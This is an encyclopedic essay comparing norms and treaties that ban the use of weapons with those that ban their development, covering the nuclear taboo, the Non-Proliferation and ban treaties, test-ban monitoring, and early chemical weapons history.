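# Norms Against Using a Technology and Norms Against Developing It

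## What a prohibition can forbid: research, development, possession and use

Norms against a technology are shared standards under which states, companies or scientists avoid it entirely, or at least refrain from using it against other people. A use norm forbids using the technology against someone but allows people to build and keep it. A development norm forbids designing, testing or building it, so that there should never be anything to use. The norm on nuclear weapons is mainly a use norm. Most governments treat a first strike as close to unthinkable, but five states hold nuclear arsenals lawfully under treaty. Biological weapons fall under a development norm. The Biological Weapons Convention has forbidden its parties to develop them since 1975.

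Governments wrote most of the formal rules with weapons in mind, and the treaties show most clearly what a prohibition can forbid. Scientists have also adopted their own norms, and people now debate whether similar restrictions could apply to the most capable AI systems.

### Norm, taboo and stigma

Much of the vocabulary comes from the study of nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who traced how those weapons came to seem abhorrent, defined a norm in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) as a standard of right or wrong, a rule for behaviour "for a given identity". The last phrase means that a norm binds people or states because of their identity, for example as doctors, as soldiers, or as a state that wants others to think it civilised.

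A taboo is an especially forceful norm that protects people from conduct they see as dangerous. It usually concerns things that one does not do, say or touch. An outsider can observe some of its features: there is a prohibition, it concerns a danger, and people expect awful or uncertain consequences if anyone breaks it. But people must also regard the prohibition as a taboo for it to be one. Tannenwald counted the rule against the first use of nuclear weapons as a taboo, but conceded that it is an odd one, in contrast to the Hindu taboo on eating beef. The nuclear rule had no explicit legal ban behind it, and it does not entirely stop states from acquiring the weapons or openly preparing to use them.

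A norm is a belief about how people should act, which is separate from how they do act. The nuclear taboo is the belief that nobody should use the weapons first. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, but that could have other causes. A state may hold back because it has too few weapons, because it fears retaliation, or because no good occasion came up. The political scientist Scott Sagan made roughly this objection, arguing that a prudent tradition explains non-use better than a taboo does. Tannenwald answered with evidence of how leaders thought and talked, since beliefs show up in private meetings, diplomatic statements and opinion polls. People also break norms that they and everyone around them still hold. So conduct alone is weak evidence of a norm's strength, whether it is a clean record or a single breach. But when states repeat a restraint for long enough, whatever their first reasons,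 it can become a convention and then an obligation.

Stigma is the disgrace that attaches to an object, an activity or the people who engage in it. Many norms carry no stigma. A state that breaks a tariff agreement, for example, may face consequences but is not disgraced. According to Tannenwald, a first step in stigmatising an object is to put it in a different category from things that otherwise resemble it. A United Nations commission did this in 1948, when it defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, together with any future weapon of comparable effect.

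It matters whether stigma attaches to a weapon or to its use. An old military argument holds that a weapon is morally neutral and that only the way someone uses it can be right or wrong. People who accept this will direct their disgust at the act. If they come to see the weapon itself as abhorrent, their disgust can in principle extend to anyone who builds or stores it.

### From the laboratory to the battlefield

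Sleeping fog is a hypothetical weapon, an aerosol that puts everyone who breathes it to sleep for a day, though some never wake.

A prohibition can cover any of several activities, as the example of a weapon that sprays anaesthetic shows. In research, chemists study how fine droplets carry an anaesthetic through the lungs into the blood. Surgeons and makers of asthma inhalers would also want to know this, and nothing is yet a weapon. Development begins when someone sets out to make the droplets hang in the air over a street and designs a canister to release them. Testing means opening a canister on a remote range with sheep downwind. Production means filling ten thousand canisters in a factory. Possession means keeping the canisters in a depot, even if the government bought or captured them rather than making them. Transfer means giving or selling them to someone else, or handing over control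 of them. A threat means telling a neighbouring government that they may be used on its capital. Use means sending aircraft to release the anaesthetic there.

If a weapon is sprayed from aircraft, a ban on use alone would stop the spraying but still allow factories to produce the weapon. A ban on possession would eliminate stockpiles, but engineers could still finish the design and keep the drawings. A ban on development would prohibit that design work but still allow chemists to study droplets. Only a ban on research would stop the chemists, and it would also prevent their work from leading to an inhaler. In real programmes these stages overlap, since engineers test while they develop and somebody already possesses the prototype.

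### Seven treaties and their verbs

Treaties differ widely in which of these activities they forbid. Governments signed the oldest text here, the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, at The Hague in 1899. Its parties agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object is to spread asphyxiating or harmful gas. The *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), known as the Geneva Protocol, extends the ban on use to poison gas in general and to "bacteriological methods of warfare".

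The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets different duties for two classes of state. States that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and all other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The 1972 convention on biological weapons, summarised on UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* page, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention each cover a whole class of weapon. A 1995 protocol covers laser weapons with permanent blindness as an intended effect. The *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* of 2017, the newest of these texts, has the longest list of prohibited acts.

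In the table, "yes" marks an act that the treaty forbids by name, and a dash marks one that it does not.

| Treaty | Research | Development | Testing | Production | Possession | Transfer | Threat | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague gas declaration, 1899 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes, in war between parties |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes, in war between parties |
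| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | – | – | – | Yes, for non-nuclear-weapon states | Acquisition only, for non-nuclear-weapon states | Yes: nuclear-weapon states may not give, others may not receive | – | – |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | By later interpretation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
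| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two oldest bans on use are only partial. The Hague declaration stops applying once a state that hasn't joined it enters the war. It also covers only projectiles, so an army could release the sleeping fog from a sprayer on the ground without breaching it. Parties to the Geneva Protocol are bound only "as between themselves". In *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders (2025) reads this as a contract that lets one belligerent retaliate with the same weapons if another breaks it, and that never protected colonies, insurgents or states that had not joined. Several governments stated this explicitly in reservations. Parties to the later biological and chemical conventions promised never to do what those treaties forbid under any circumstances, so one state's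 breach does not release the others.

The biological convention has a small gap under "use" because Article I does not list use among the forbidden acts. The parties filled the gap by interpretation. In the *Final Document* of their 1996 review conference, they reaffirmed that any use without a peaceful purpose is "effectively a violation" of the article. The dash under "threat" is harder to fill, because a government that keeps weapons to deter others is making a threat by keeping them. No nuclear-armed state has joined the one treaty that forbids threats.

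Prohibitions have not moved steadily over time from late stages to early ones. The laser protocol came 23 years after the biological convention and bans much less.

No treaty in the table forbids research. Governments considered forbidding it in the early 1920s but gave up the idea. Zanders recounts that a subcommittee on gas at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 concluded that nobody could prohibit, restrict or supervise research that might discover new war gases. It also thought limits on manufacture impracticable, because peacetime industry used several of the gases in growing amounts. Officers advising the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, had already taken a similar view, and added that limits on peacetime production would not stop anyone using gas in war. The French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture,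 which would be harder than preventing the manufacture of guns.

Lord Robert Cecil, one of the architects of the League of Nations, proposed appealing to scientists to publish whatever they discovered about poison gas, on the theory that states would gain little from a weapon everyone understood. The League's committee on intellectual cooperation replied that it could suggest no way to induce scientists to do this.

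Some of this came from military men's reluctance to give up a weapon, and the Chemical Weapons Convention later banned the manufacture they had thought impossible to ban. Their judgement about research has held up better. Both nuclear treaties in the table affirm an "inalienable right" to research nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

### Why the stage matters

Use is the easiest stage to condemn because it has a victim, it happens at a particular moment, and the perpetrator is usually obvious, though a deliberate outbreak of disease might pass for a natural one. Tannenwald describes the nuclear taboo as a "bright line" norm, meaning that any use would immediately change the situation for everyone.

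Development rarely has such a line. The sleeping fog is developed in laboratories, out of public view, over years of steps that each look much like the one before. Most of the work is dual use and could equally lead to a better anaesthetic. A legal ban does not make the boundary easy to see. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *The Norm against Biological Weapons*, a chapter of a teaching course, notes that the biological convention offers little specific guidance on when research becomes military.

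Testing is a partial exception. A nuclear test happens at a particular time and place, and atmospheric tests scattered fallout over people who had no part in the arms race. Tannenwald found that fear of this fallout set off the largest antinuclear protests of the 1950s. Under public pressure, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing in 1958 and banned atmospheric tests in 1963, the first time anyone had banned the testing of a weapon. An early stage of a technology seems easier to condemn when that stage itself harms people.

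The argument for going further than a ban on use is that such a ban lets states keep stockpiles. Under the Geneva Protocol, as EU Non-Proliferation eLearning points out, states could lawfully make and hold biological weapons "just in case". A government that is losing a war may be tempted to use its stockpile. Stored weapons can also leak, burn or fall into the wrong hands without anyone deciding to use them. The parties to the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* address both dangers in its preamble. They cite the risk of detonation "by accident, miscalculation or design" and call complete elimination the only way to guarantee that nobody uses nuclear weapons again.

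Another reason to prohibit more than use is warning time, since a state does not break a ban on use until the day it attacks. Zanders relates that in 1924 a League committee concluded that a hostile neighbour with a large chemical industry could do its research in secret, convert ordinary chemical works to weapons production, and attack a population that had made no preparations.

One drawback of banning development is that it weakens deterrence. While each side may keep gas and retaliate with it, each has a selfish reason to keep an agreement not to use it. Once the others have destroyed their stocks, a side that secretly kept some no longer risks retaliation with gas, though it may still face other weapons. Honest parties then rely much more on verifying that others are complying, which is hardest in the early stages, when the work is least visible and most resembles something else.

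A strict prohibition can also block peaceful uses. A rule strict enough to stop the fog's designers might also stop anaesthetists. It could hinder defence too, since the makers of a gas mask have to know what the mask must keep out. The League's officers wanted gas research to continue partly for that reason. Drafters have mostly responded with exceptions. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, international safeguards must avoid hampering economic or technological development. The biological convention uses a general purpose criterion, which bans materials according to the purpose for which someone holds them rather than by a list of substances. Such exceptions allow medicine and industry to continue, but they also make it easier to hide violations.

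States that prohibit one stage of a technology can later prohibit others. *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), an article on Zanders's website, The Trench, credits the 1925 ban on use with laying the foundations for the later conventions on biological and chemical weapons. A ban on possession may also strengthen the norm against use. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* expresses this hope for the 2017 treaty, which 74 states had ratified by September 2025. How much the treaty can influence governments that have not joined is much less certain.

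A norm against use depends on an interval between making a weapon and deciding whether to use it, because the norm bears on that decision. Suppose a tank of sleeping gas bursts at the factory and kills people in the next town. The government could truthfully report that it had kept the norm, since nobody had used the weapon. A gas accident like this stays local, but an engineered organism could spread far beyond the laboratory, and an AI system might do serious harm while still inside the company that is building it. These cases raise the questions of how much a use norm is worth when harm can come before use, and whether people can come to see making a technology as disgraceful, as they have learned to see using it.

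## Nuclear weapons: a taboo on use alongside lawful arsenals

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although more countries have acquired them. In the 1950s, the Americans in charge of nuclear weapons expected them to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the whole world would accept their use as soon as people could get them. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought that smaller "tactical" weapons, intended for the battlefield, would inevitably come to count as conventional arms. Many of the uses these men planned for now seem close to unthinkable.

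Tannenwald attributes much of this to a taboo, which she believes restrained leaders even when they had no retaliation to fear. The taboo covers only first use, so a state that answers a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons does not break it. Even so, Tannenwald expects that if a rogue state used a nuclear weapon on American troops, the United States would face strong pressure to respond with conventional weapons.

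She looks for evidence of the taboo in what people said, the rules they accepted and what they did. Her most convincing evidence comes from people who wanted the taboo gone. In October 1953 Dulles told the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". The meeting was secret, so he had no reason to say this to please the peace movement. The rules include treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of whole regions, and promises by the nuclear powers not to use them against countries that have none. Over time, NATO relied less on nuclear weapons, the US army and marines gave theirs up, and governments paid for conventional forces that could do the same work.

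The Soviet Union built up its conventional forces in the late 1960s so that it would not have to start a nuclear exchange in Europe. Spending of this kind is harder to dismiss as rhetoric, but a government that merely feared escalation might have done the same. Tannenwald is confident that Soviet leaders were prudent, but much less sure that they held any moral belief about nuclear weapons.

She also admits that the taboo is incomplete. If it were fully robust, she writes, states would stop planning for nuclear war and get rid of their arsenals. She claims that they have come part of the way, and that first use has lost its legitimacy for almost every purpose except as a last resort. The International Court of Justice had reached roughly the same position in 1996, when it advised that using nuclear weapons is generally unlawful but could not decide whether this held for a state defending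 its own survival.

### A taboo the United States did not want

The atomic bomb carried little stigma in 1945. About 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and at first only pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists protested. President Harry Truman had doubts sooner than most. The day after Nagasaki, he ordered a halt to atomic bombing, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he put the bombs under a new civilian commission and reserved the decision to use them for the president. He later ordered a huge build-up of the weapons, but by then the government was already treating them differently from conventional weapons.

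Poison gas offered a precedent, since armies had used it in the First World War but not in the Second. The comparison with gas worried American officials. When reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, the War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, began a publicity campaign to play them down. Tannenwald suspects they feared people would come to see the bomb as a kind of poison.

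After the hydrogen bomb tests of the mid-1950s, many people came to see nuclear weapons as more like gas or germs than very large explosives. Scientists had by then found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. Churches, students, housewives and prominent researchers joined protests against fallout, which changed how the public saw the weapons. From the mid-1950s, most Americans told pollsters that they opposed using nuclear weapons first, well before most of their leaders considered a no-first-use policy.

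The Soviet Union encouraged all this because it had the larger conventional army and depended less on nuclear weapons, so a norm against using them would constrain the Americans more. A communist-led peace council launched the Stockholm petition of 1950, which called for a ban, and 500 million people signed it. Tannenwald doubts that Soviet propaganda could have created the taboo alone. American leaders could have dismissed the propaganda more easily if Western protesters and developing countries had not been asking for much the same thing.

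President Dwight Eisenhower's administration resisted the taboo. From 1953 its official policy was to treat nuclear weapons as being as available for use as other munitions, and in 1954 NATO adopted plans to use them against a Soviet invasion. Dulles gave speeches attacking the "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional arms. Western governments also kept peace groups under surveillance and withheld information about radiation from the public. These efforts failed. In 1958 Eisenhower told Dulles that as much as two-thirds of the world, and half of American opinion, opposed the course they had been following. Neither man shared the taboo, but both had to deal with growing public support for it.

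Countries without nuclear weapons kept pressing at the United Nations for a ban on using them. From 1961 the non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, had enough votes in the General Assembly to pass resolutions that called for such a ban and equated the use of nuclear weapons with crimes against humanity. The United States voted against these resolutions, but its arms control officials argued in private that it had to show some progress. In 1967 it accepted its first legal limit on using nuclear weapons by joining an agreement that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

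By then some senior officials believed in the taboo themselves. Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretaries of defence and state for most of the 1960s, indicated that they would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first. President Richard Nixon, who took office in 1969, talked with his adviser Henry Kissinger about using a nuclear weapon against North Vietnam. According to Tannenwald, Nixon and Kissinger knew that other people's beliefs ruled it out, whatever their own views.

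The taboo developed partly through luck. Tannenwald grants that it might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman. Nuclear weapons were also hard to make, so they spread slowly and the taboo had time to become established.

### Deterrence and the Non-Proliferation Treaty bargain

Deterrence works by convincing a possible attacker that the response would harm it more than the attack could benefit it. This requires weapons and an attacker who believes they might be used. A taboo on first use does not rule out retaliation, so two states can both hold the taboo, keep their missiles ready, and deter each other from a nuclear attack.

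The taboo is harder to reconcile with threats to use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks. NATO's 1954 plans allowed its commanders to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons, which would have been first use. Because the United States had promised to defend its allies in this way, it refused to renounce first use publicly, even while McNamara and Rusk were quietly renouncing it.

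Whether such a threat can still deter anyone depends on how deterrence works. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025), an article on why states have not used the bomb, separates two mechanisms that other scholars tend to treat as one. In the first, nuclear retaliation would be so terrible that even a small chance of it is enough to stop an attack. In the second, the prospect of retaliation deters an enemy only as far as the enemy believes the threat, so a state has to show that it is resolved to carry it out. A taboo does little damage to the first mechanism but is a bigger problem for the second, which is partly why the Eisenhower administration wanted its tactical weapons to look usable.

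Tannenwald goes further and argues that the taboo made deterrence between the superpowers more stable by becoming part of what each expected of the other. The superpowers set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow on the assumption that neither meant to start a nuclear war and that any launch would probably be a mistake. In 1972 they signed a treaty against missile defences that left each of them open to the other's missiles.

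Under a related compromise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without the bomb agreed to forgo it. In return, they kept access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament. Tannenwald describes the five as holding their arsenals only until complete disarmament, but the treaty sets no date for this. So most countries face a norm against making or acquiring the bomb, while the five mainly face a norm against using it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

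The non-nuclear members have since tried to get more out of the bargain. In 1978 the nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against them, though only as a political commitment. When the members had to decide in 1995 whether to prolong the treaty, they extended it indefinitely as part of a package that included a commitment to conclude a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026).

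### Does the taboo make arsenals more acceptable?

Supporters of abolishing nuclear weapons might worry that a taboo on use helps preserve the arsenals. If everyone trusts that nobody will fire first, people start to see the weapons as a source of safety and feel less urgency about getting rid of them.

Some of the history supports this. On Tannenwald's account, agreements that entrenched the taboo became possible in the 1960s because people widely accepted that nuclear weapons were for deterrence and not for use. That view is a reason to reject first use, but also a reason to keep the weapons. India is a clearer case, because restraint in use became an argument for owning the bomb. Its leaders had called nuclear weapons immoral for years. After testing its own in May 1998, India adopted a policy of no first use, pledged never to use the weapons against non-nuclear states, and criticised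 the older nuclear powers for keeping first-use doctrines.

The timing counts against the strong form of the charge. The American build-up began under Truman, when there was hardly any taboo, and continued under Eisenhower, whose administration was trying to prevent one. The taboo also didn't stop people from opposing possession of the weapons. In the early 1980s millions of Europeans demonstrated against the deployment of new NATO missiles, and the American Catholic bishops published a scathing moral critique of deterrence itself. These protests helped bring President Ronald Reagan's administration back to arms control talks, though they came nowhere near abolishing the arsenals.

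The taboo has also stopped people from building certain weapons. In 1977 and 1978 a public campaign opposed the neutron bomb, a small warhead with less blast and heat than others but more radiation. It was hardly more inhumane than the huge warheads already in the American arsenal, and in principle it fitted the traditional rules of just war better than they did. Protesters feared that it would make nuclear weapons seem more usable, and President Jimmy Carter did not put it into production. A few years earlier the United States had given up a programme of nuclear explosions for industrial purposes, partly because of doubts about its feasibility and environmental effects, and partly because it hindered arms control. The strategist Thomas Schelling thought the decisive argument was that such explosions would get the world used to nuclear blasts.

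In both cases people opposed a device that nobody had used against an enemy, partly to protect the norm against use. The stigma affected new devices that might have blurred the line between nuclear and ordinary explosives much more than it affected the thousands of warheads already in storage. The taboo probably made existing arsenals easier to defend in public, but there is little sign that it caused anyone to build them.

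### Prudence, fragility and the last resort

Sagan's objection, that leaders held back out of prudence, is difficult to refute because prudence covers so many motives. A leader might fear retaliation from the victim or a nuclear-armed ally, or fear setting a precedent that would make it easier for others to use nuclear weapons later. Tannenwald's reply relies on how leaders talked. The Dulles quotation is good evidence of that kind, but it shows only that he felt constrained by other people's morals, which made respecting the taboo a matter of prudence for him.

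The two views differ more sharply over what would happen after a breach. A tradition that rests on precedent may end once somebody breaks it, because the others then feel free to follow. People who hold a taboo can keep holding it and treat the offender as an outlaw. Tannenwald thinks this could happen if terrorists or a rogue state used a nuclear weapon, but that first use by the United States would be a much harder case. She concedes that the nuclear taboo is more fragile than the incest taboo, which survives many violations. A nuclear attack is very public, and the community of states that would have to contain the damage is small.

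Other critics ask how there can be a taboo on something that states openly prepare to do. She answers that such norms raise the standard an exception has to meet and rarely make a violation impossible. This fairly describes how the range of acceptable uses has narrowed since the 1950s, but it still allows nuclear use as a last resort, when a government would be most tempted.

Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. The historian Avner Cohen found that Israeli leaders were reluctant to consider using nuclear weapons in the wars of 1967 and 1973, partly because of the emerging global norm against their use. Russia dropped the Soviet pledge of no first use in 1993, and in 2000 it lowered its threshold further to allow a nuclear response to a conventional attack. Goddard and Larkin note that President Vladimir Putin has used nuclear threats to discourage American and European support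 for Ukraine since invading it in 2022. Either prudence or a taboo could explain why he has not carried them out.

### Would the public object?

If the taboo is a belief, researchers can try to measure it. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino showed Americans a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, and the president could destroy the site with either a conventional or a nuclear strike. Both would kill about the same number of civilians, but the chance of success varied between groups. When each strike had a 90 percent chance, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike had only a 45 percent chance, about half did.

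Sagan and Valentino set a harder test in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their scenario, the United States is fighting a ground war in Iran and can either march on Tehran and lose 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear weapon on the city of Mashhad to shock the government into surrender. About 56 percent of respondents preferred the bomb to the march when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 percent preferred it when it would kill two million. In both versions, nearly 60 percent said they would approve if the president ordered the nuclear strike. Support was higher still in a third group, which read about a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000.

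Goddard and Larkin report that Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that norms only weakly constrain what the public will support. Later work with Janina Dill found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel. People had some aversion to nuclear weapons. They preferred conventional weapons when these worked equally well, and supported nuclear use less as civilian deaths rose. But this aversion was much weaker than a taboo, because it yielded when nuclear weapons offered a better chance of success.

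Other researchers dispute how much the surveys show. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment in 2020, adding tests of what people knew about the laws of war and how they responded to moral arguments. They found that norms against targeting civilians significantly restrained opinion. In further studies, support for nuclear use fell when participants learned about its disadvantages. Reid Pauly examined war games that American officials and experts played during the Cold War, and found that the players worried about retaliation and about being seen as warmongers.

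These replies weaken the finding about the public but don't quite restore the evidence for a taboo. Carpenter and Montgomery's norm protects civilians from any weapon, so it would allow a nuclear strike on a warship at sea. But respondents in the original surveys read a short story in which nobody campaigned against the strike, whereas American leaders in the 1950s felt constrained by organised protest and allied opinion, which a questionnaire cannot reproduce. The surveys do undermine the common assumption that public revulsion would stop a president even if nobody argued against a strike.

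Goddard and Larkin think the whole debate focuses too much on whether norms are strong enough to restrain states. People also argue over norms and use them to justify what they want. They apply this to precision nuclear weapons, which combine a low yield with accurate guidance. Greater accuracy should make no difference if states have avoided nuclear use because they think the weapons are inherently horrific. But if they have avoided it because nuclear weapons kill so many civilians, a weapon that kills fewer could seem acceptable to use. An official might then defend a nuclear strike by appealing to the norm of sparing civilians.

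### A treaty against having the bomb

*Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) traces the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons partly to many non-nuclear states' frustration with slow progress on disarmament. Activists helped win the support of 122 states for the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had left deterrence in place while disarmament was pending, but the new treaty's supporters rejected nuclear weapons altogether because of their effects on people. They hoped to stigmatise developing and keeping the weapons as well as using them.

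None of the 74 states that had ratified the treaty by September 2025 has nuclear weapons, and Rusten describes the five recognised nuclear powers as fiercely opposed to it. The treaty therefore legally binds only states without nuclear weapons, and those that also belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had already promised not to acquire any.

The parties to the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Jiji Press (2026), in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, reported that they adopted a declaration condemning "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". The declaration thus rejects the justification for possessing nuclear weapons that the taboo on using them does not challenge. The parties also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating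 a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

There is little evidence so far that the treaty has changed what nuclear-armed states do. Its members used the declaration to express alarm at growing reliance on deterrence and at the modernisation of arsenals, and Goddard and Larkin report that practically all the nuclear states are modernising theirs. Supporters can reasonably answer that stigma takes time. The taboo on use also began as a demand by people whom the US government tried to ignore, and it took most of the 1950s to have much effect. But Eisenhower faced that demand from American voters and close allies, whereas the ban treaty gets most of its support from governments with far less influence over nuclear-armed states.

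### Test explosions: a step that outsiders can detect

The norm against nuclear testing has a narrower target. A state that has designed a warhead will usually want to explode one to check that it works, and states have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. The five recognised nuclear powers take this to mean any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. They may still run computer simulations and experiments that stop short of such a reaction, so the treaty does not end development, but it makes a new design harder to trust, especially for a country with little test data of its own.

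This step is suitable for a ban because other countries can detect it from far away. An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in all directions and sends out mainly compression waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Seismologists compare the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. They work out the location from when the waves reach different stations, and estimate the size from the strength of the waves. Scientists cannot tell from seismic waves alone whether an explosion was nuclear, because a large chemical blast produces similar ones. To find out, they look for radioactive particles and gases that have leaked into the air.

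The treaty's organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of stations that detect seismic waves, radioactivity, sound in the oceans and low-frequency sound in the air. In February 2026, 307 of 337 planned facilities were operating. According to a CTBTO (2026) statement, the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six North Korean tests. Smaller explosions are harder to identify. A state can also reduce the shock that reaches the rock by setting off a device inside a large underground chamber, a technique called decoupling.

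Inspectors could settle doubtful cases by visiting the site, but only once the treaty has entered into force. All 44 states listed in the treaty must ratify it first, and nine have not. The United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel have only signed it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia had ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it wanted parity with the United States. Support elsewhere is nearly universal. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant for the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, reported that a 179th state had recently ratified it.

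The table shows each nuclear-armed state's position. The last column shows how each voted in October 2025, when 168 states backed the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty.

| State | Last known test | Test ban treaty | UN vote, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1992 | Signed, not ratified | No |
| Russia | 1990 (as the Soviet Union) | Signed; withdrew ratification in 2023 | Yes |
| China | 1996 | Signed, not ratified | Yes |
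| France | 1996 | Ratified | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1991 | Ratified | Yes |
| India | 1998 | Not signed | Abstained |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Not signed | Yes |
| North Korea | 2017 | Not signed | Did not vote |
| Israel | None confirmed | Signed, not ratified | Yes |

Although the treaty is not in force, North Korea is the only state known for certain to have tested a nuclear weapon in this century. Prudence explains part of this restraint, as it does with the taboo on use. Rusten points out that the United States and Russia have the most data from past tests and the best simulations, so they would lose the most if everyone started testing again. China would have more to gain, but she thinks it is very unlikely to be the first to resume testing.

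That restraint has come under strain since October 2025. On 29 October President Donald Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the testing of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Putin had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo, and it was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or tests of delivery systems like these. Within days the US energy secretary said the tests would not include nuclear explosions. Putin told his military to draw up options for resuming tests, while his spokesman said Russia would test only if the United States did. The United States also cast the only vote against the October UN resolution supporting the treaty.

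In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. A colleague added that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, and that it looked like a single explosion. China called the allegations outright lies. The CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had detected two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500-tonne threshold, so its scientists could not determine the cause with confidence. The United States has also accused Russia of very small tests, and nobody has independently confirmed either accusation.

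The dispute is about very small nuclear explosions, which fall in the gap left by the missing ratifications. An outside observer would almost certainly notice a full-scale test, and no government denies that such a test would break the norm. With very small explosions, each government can suspect the others of cheating and cite that suspicion as a reason to test. Even efforts to improve detection can look suspicious. On 30 September 2026, the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to study how to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Russia and others had questioned similar experiments there in 2023 and 2024.

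By 9 October 2026 Trump's threat still stood, but the United States had not resumed explosive testing. In his speech *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, said that no state was openly violating the treaty but that the moratorium faced unprecedented challenges. Earlier that week Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to mutual visits to nuclear sites. Rusten suggests placing neutron detectors at the test sites, which could show whether an experiment had started a chain reaction. Until the treaty enters into force, either measure would need the consent of the governments that are accusing each other.

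## Chemical weapons: from a ban on use to a ban on development

The norm on chemical weapons has expanded from use to development, while the norm on nuclear weapons still mostly concerns use. Governments banned gas shells in 1899 and the use of gas in general in 1925, but they could still make and store as much gas as they liked. In 1993 they agreed to ban developing and keeping chemical weapons as well, and the states that declared stocks when they joined have since destroyed them.

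### Shells and cylinders

The Hague declaration of 1899 banned a weapon that nobody had yet developed. *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald's comparison of the chemical and nuclear taboos, argues that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter much.

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along six kilometres of front and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. The 1899 Hague Declaration banned only projectiles whose sole object was to spread harmful gas. *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) describes how defenders of the attack later argued that gas from fixed cylinders fell outside this ban. German interpreters also held that spreading gas was not the "sole" object of a shell that also scattered metal fragments.

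A month after the attack, a member of the British parliament asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. According to Hansard (1915), the record of parliamentary debates, the junior war minister Harold Tennant conceded that the declaration mentioned only projectiles but said that its object was obviously to prohibit the spread of gas by any means. Tennant was probably right about the declaration's purpose, though the German reading of its wording had some merit. But the same Hague conference had also adopted general rules of land warfare that banned poison and poisoned weapons, with no exception for gas released from cylinders.

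The Germans also argued, more radically, that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. If that was true, there was no reason to ban gas, however it was delivered.

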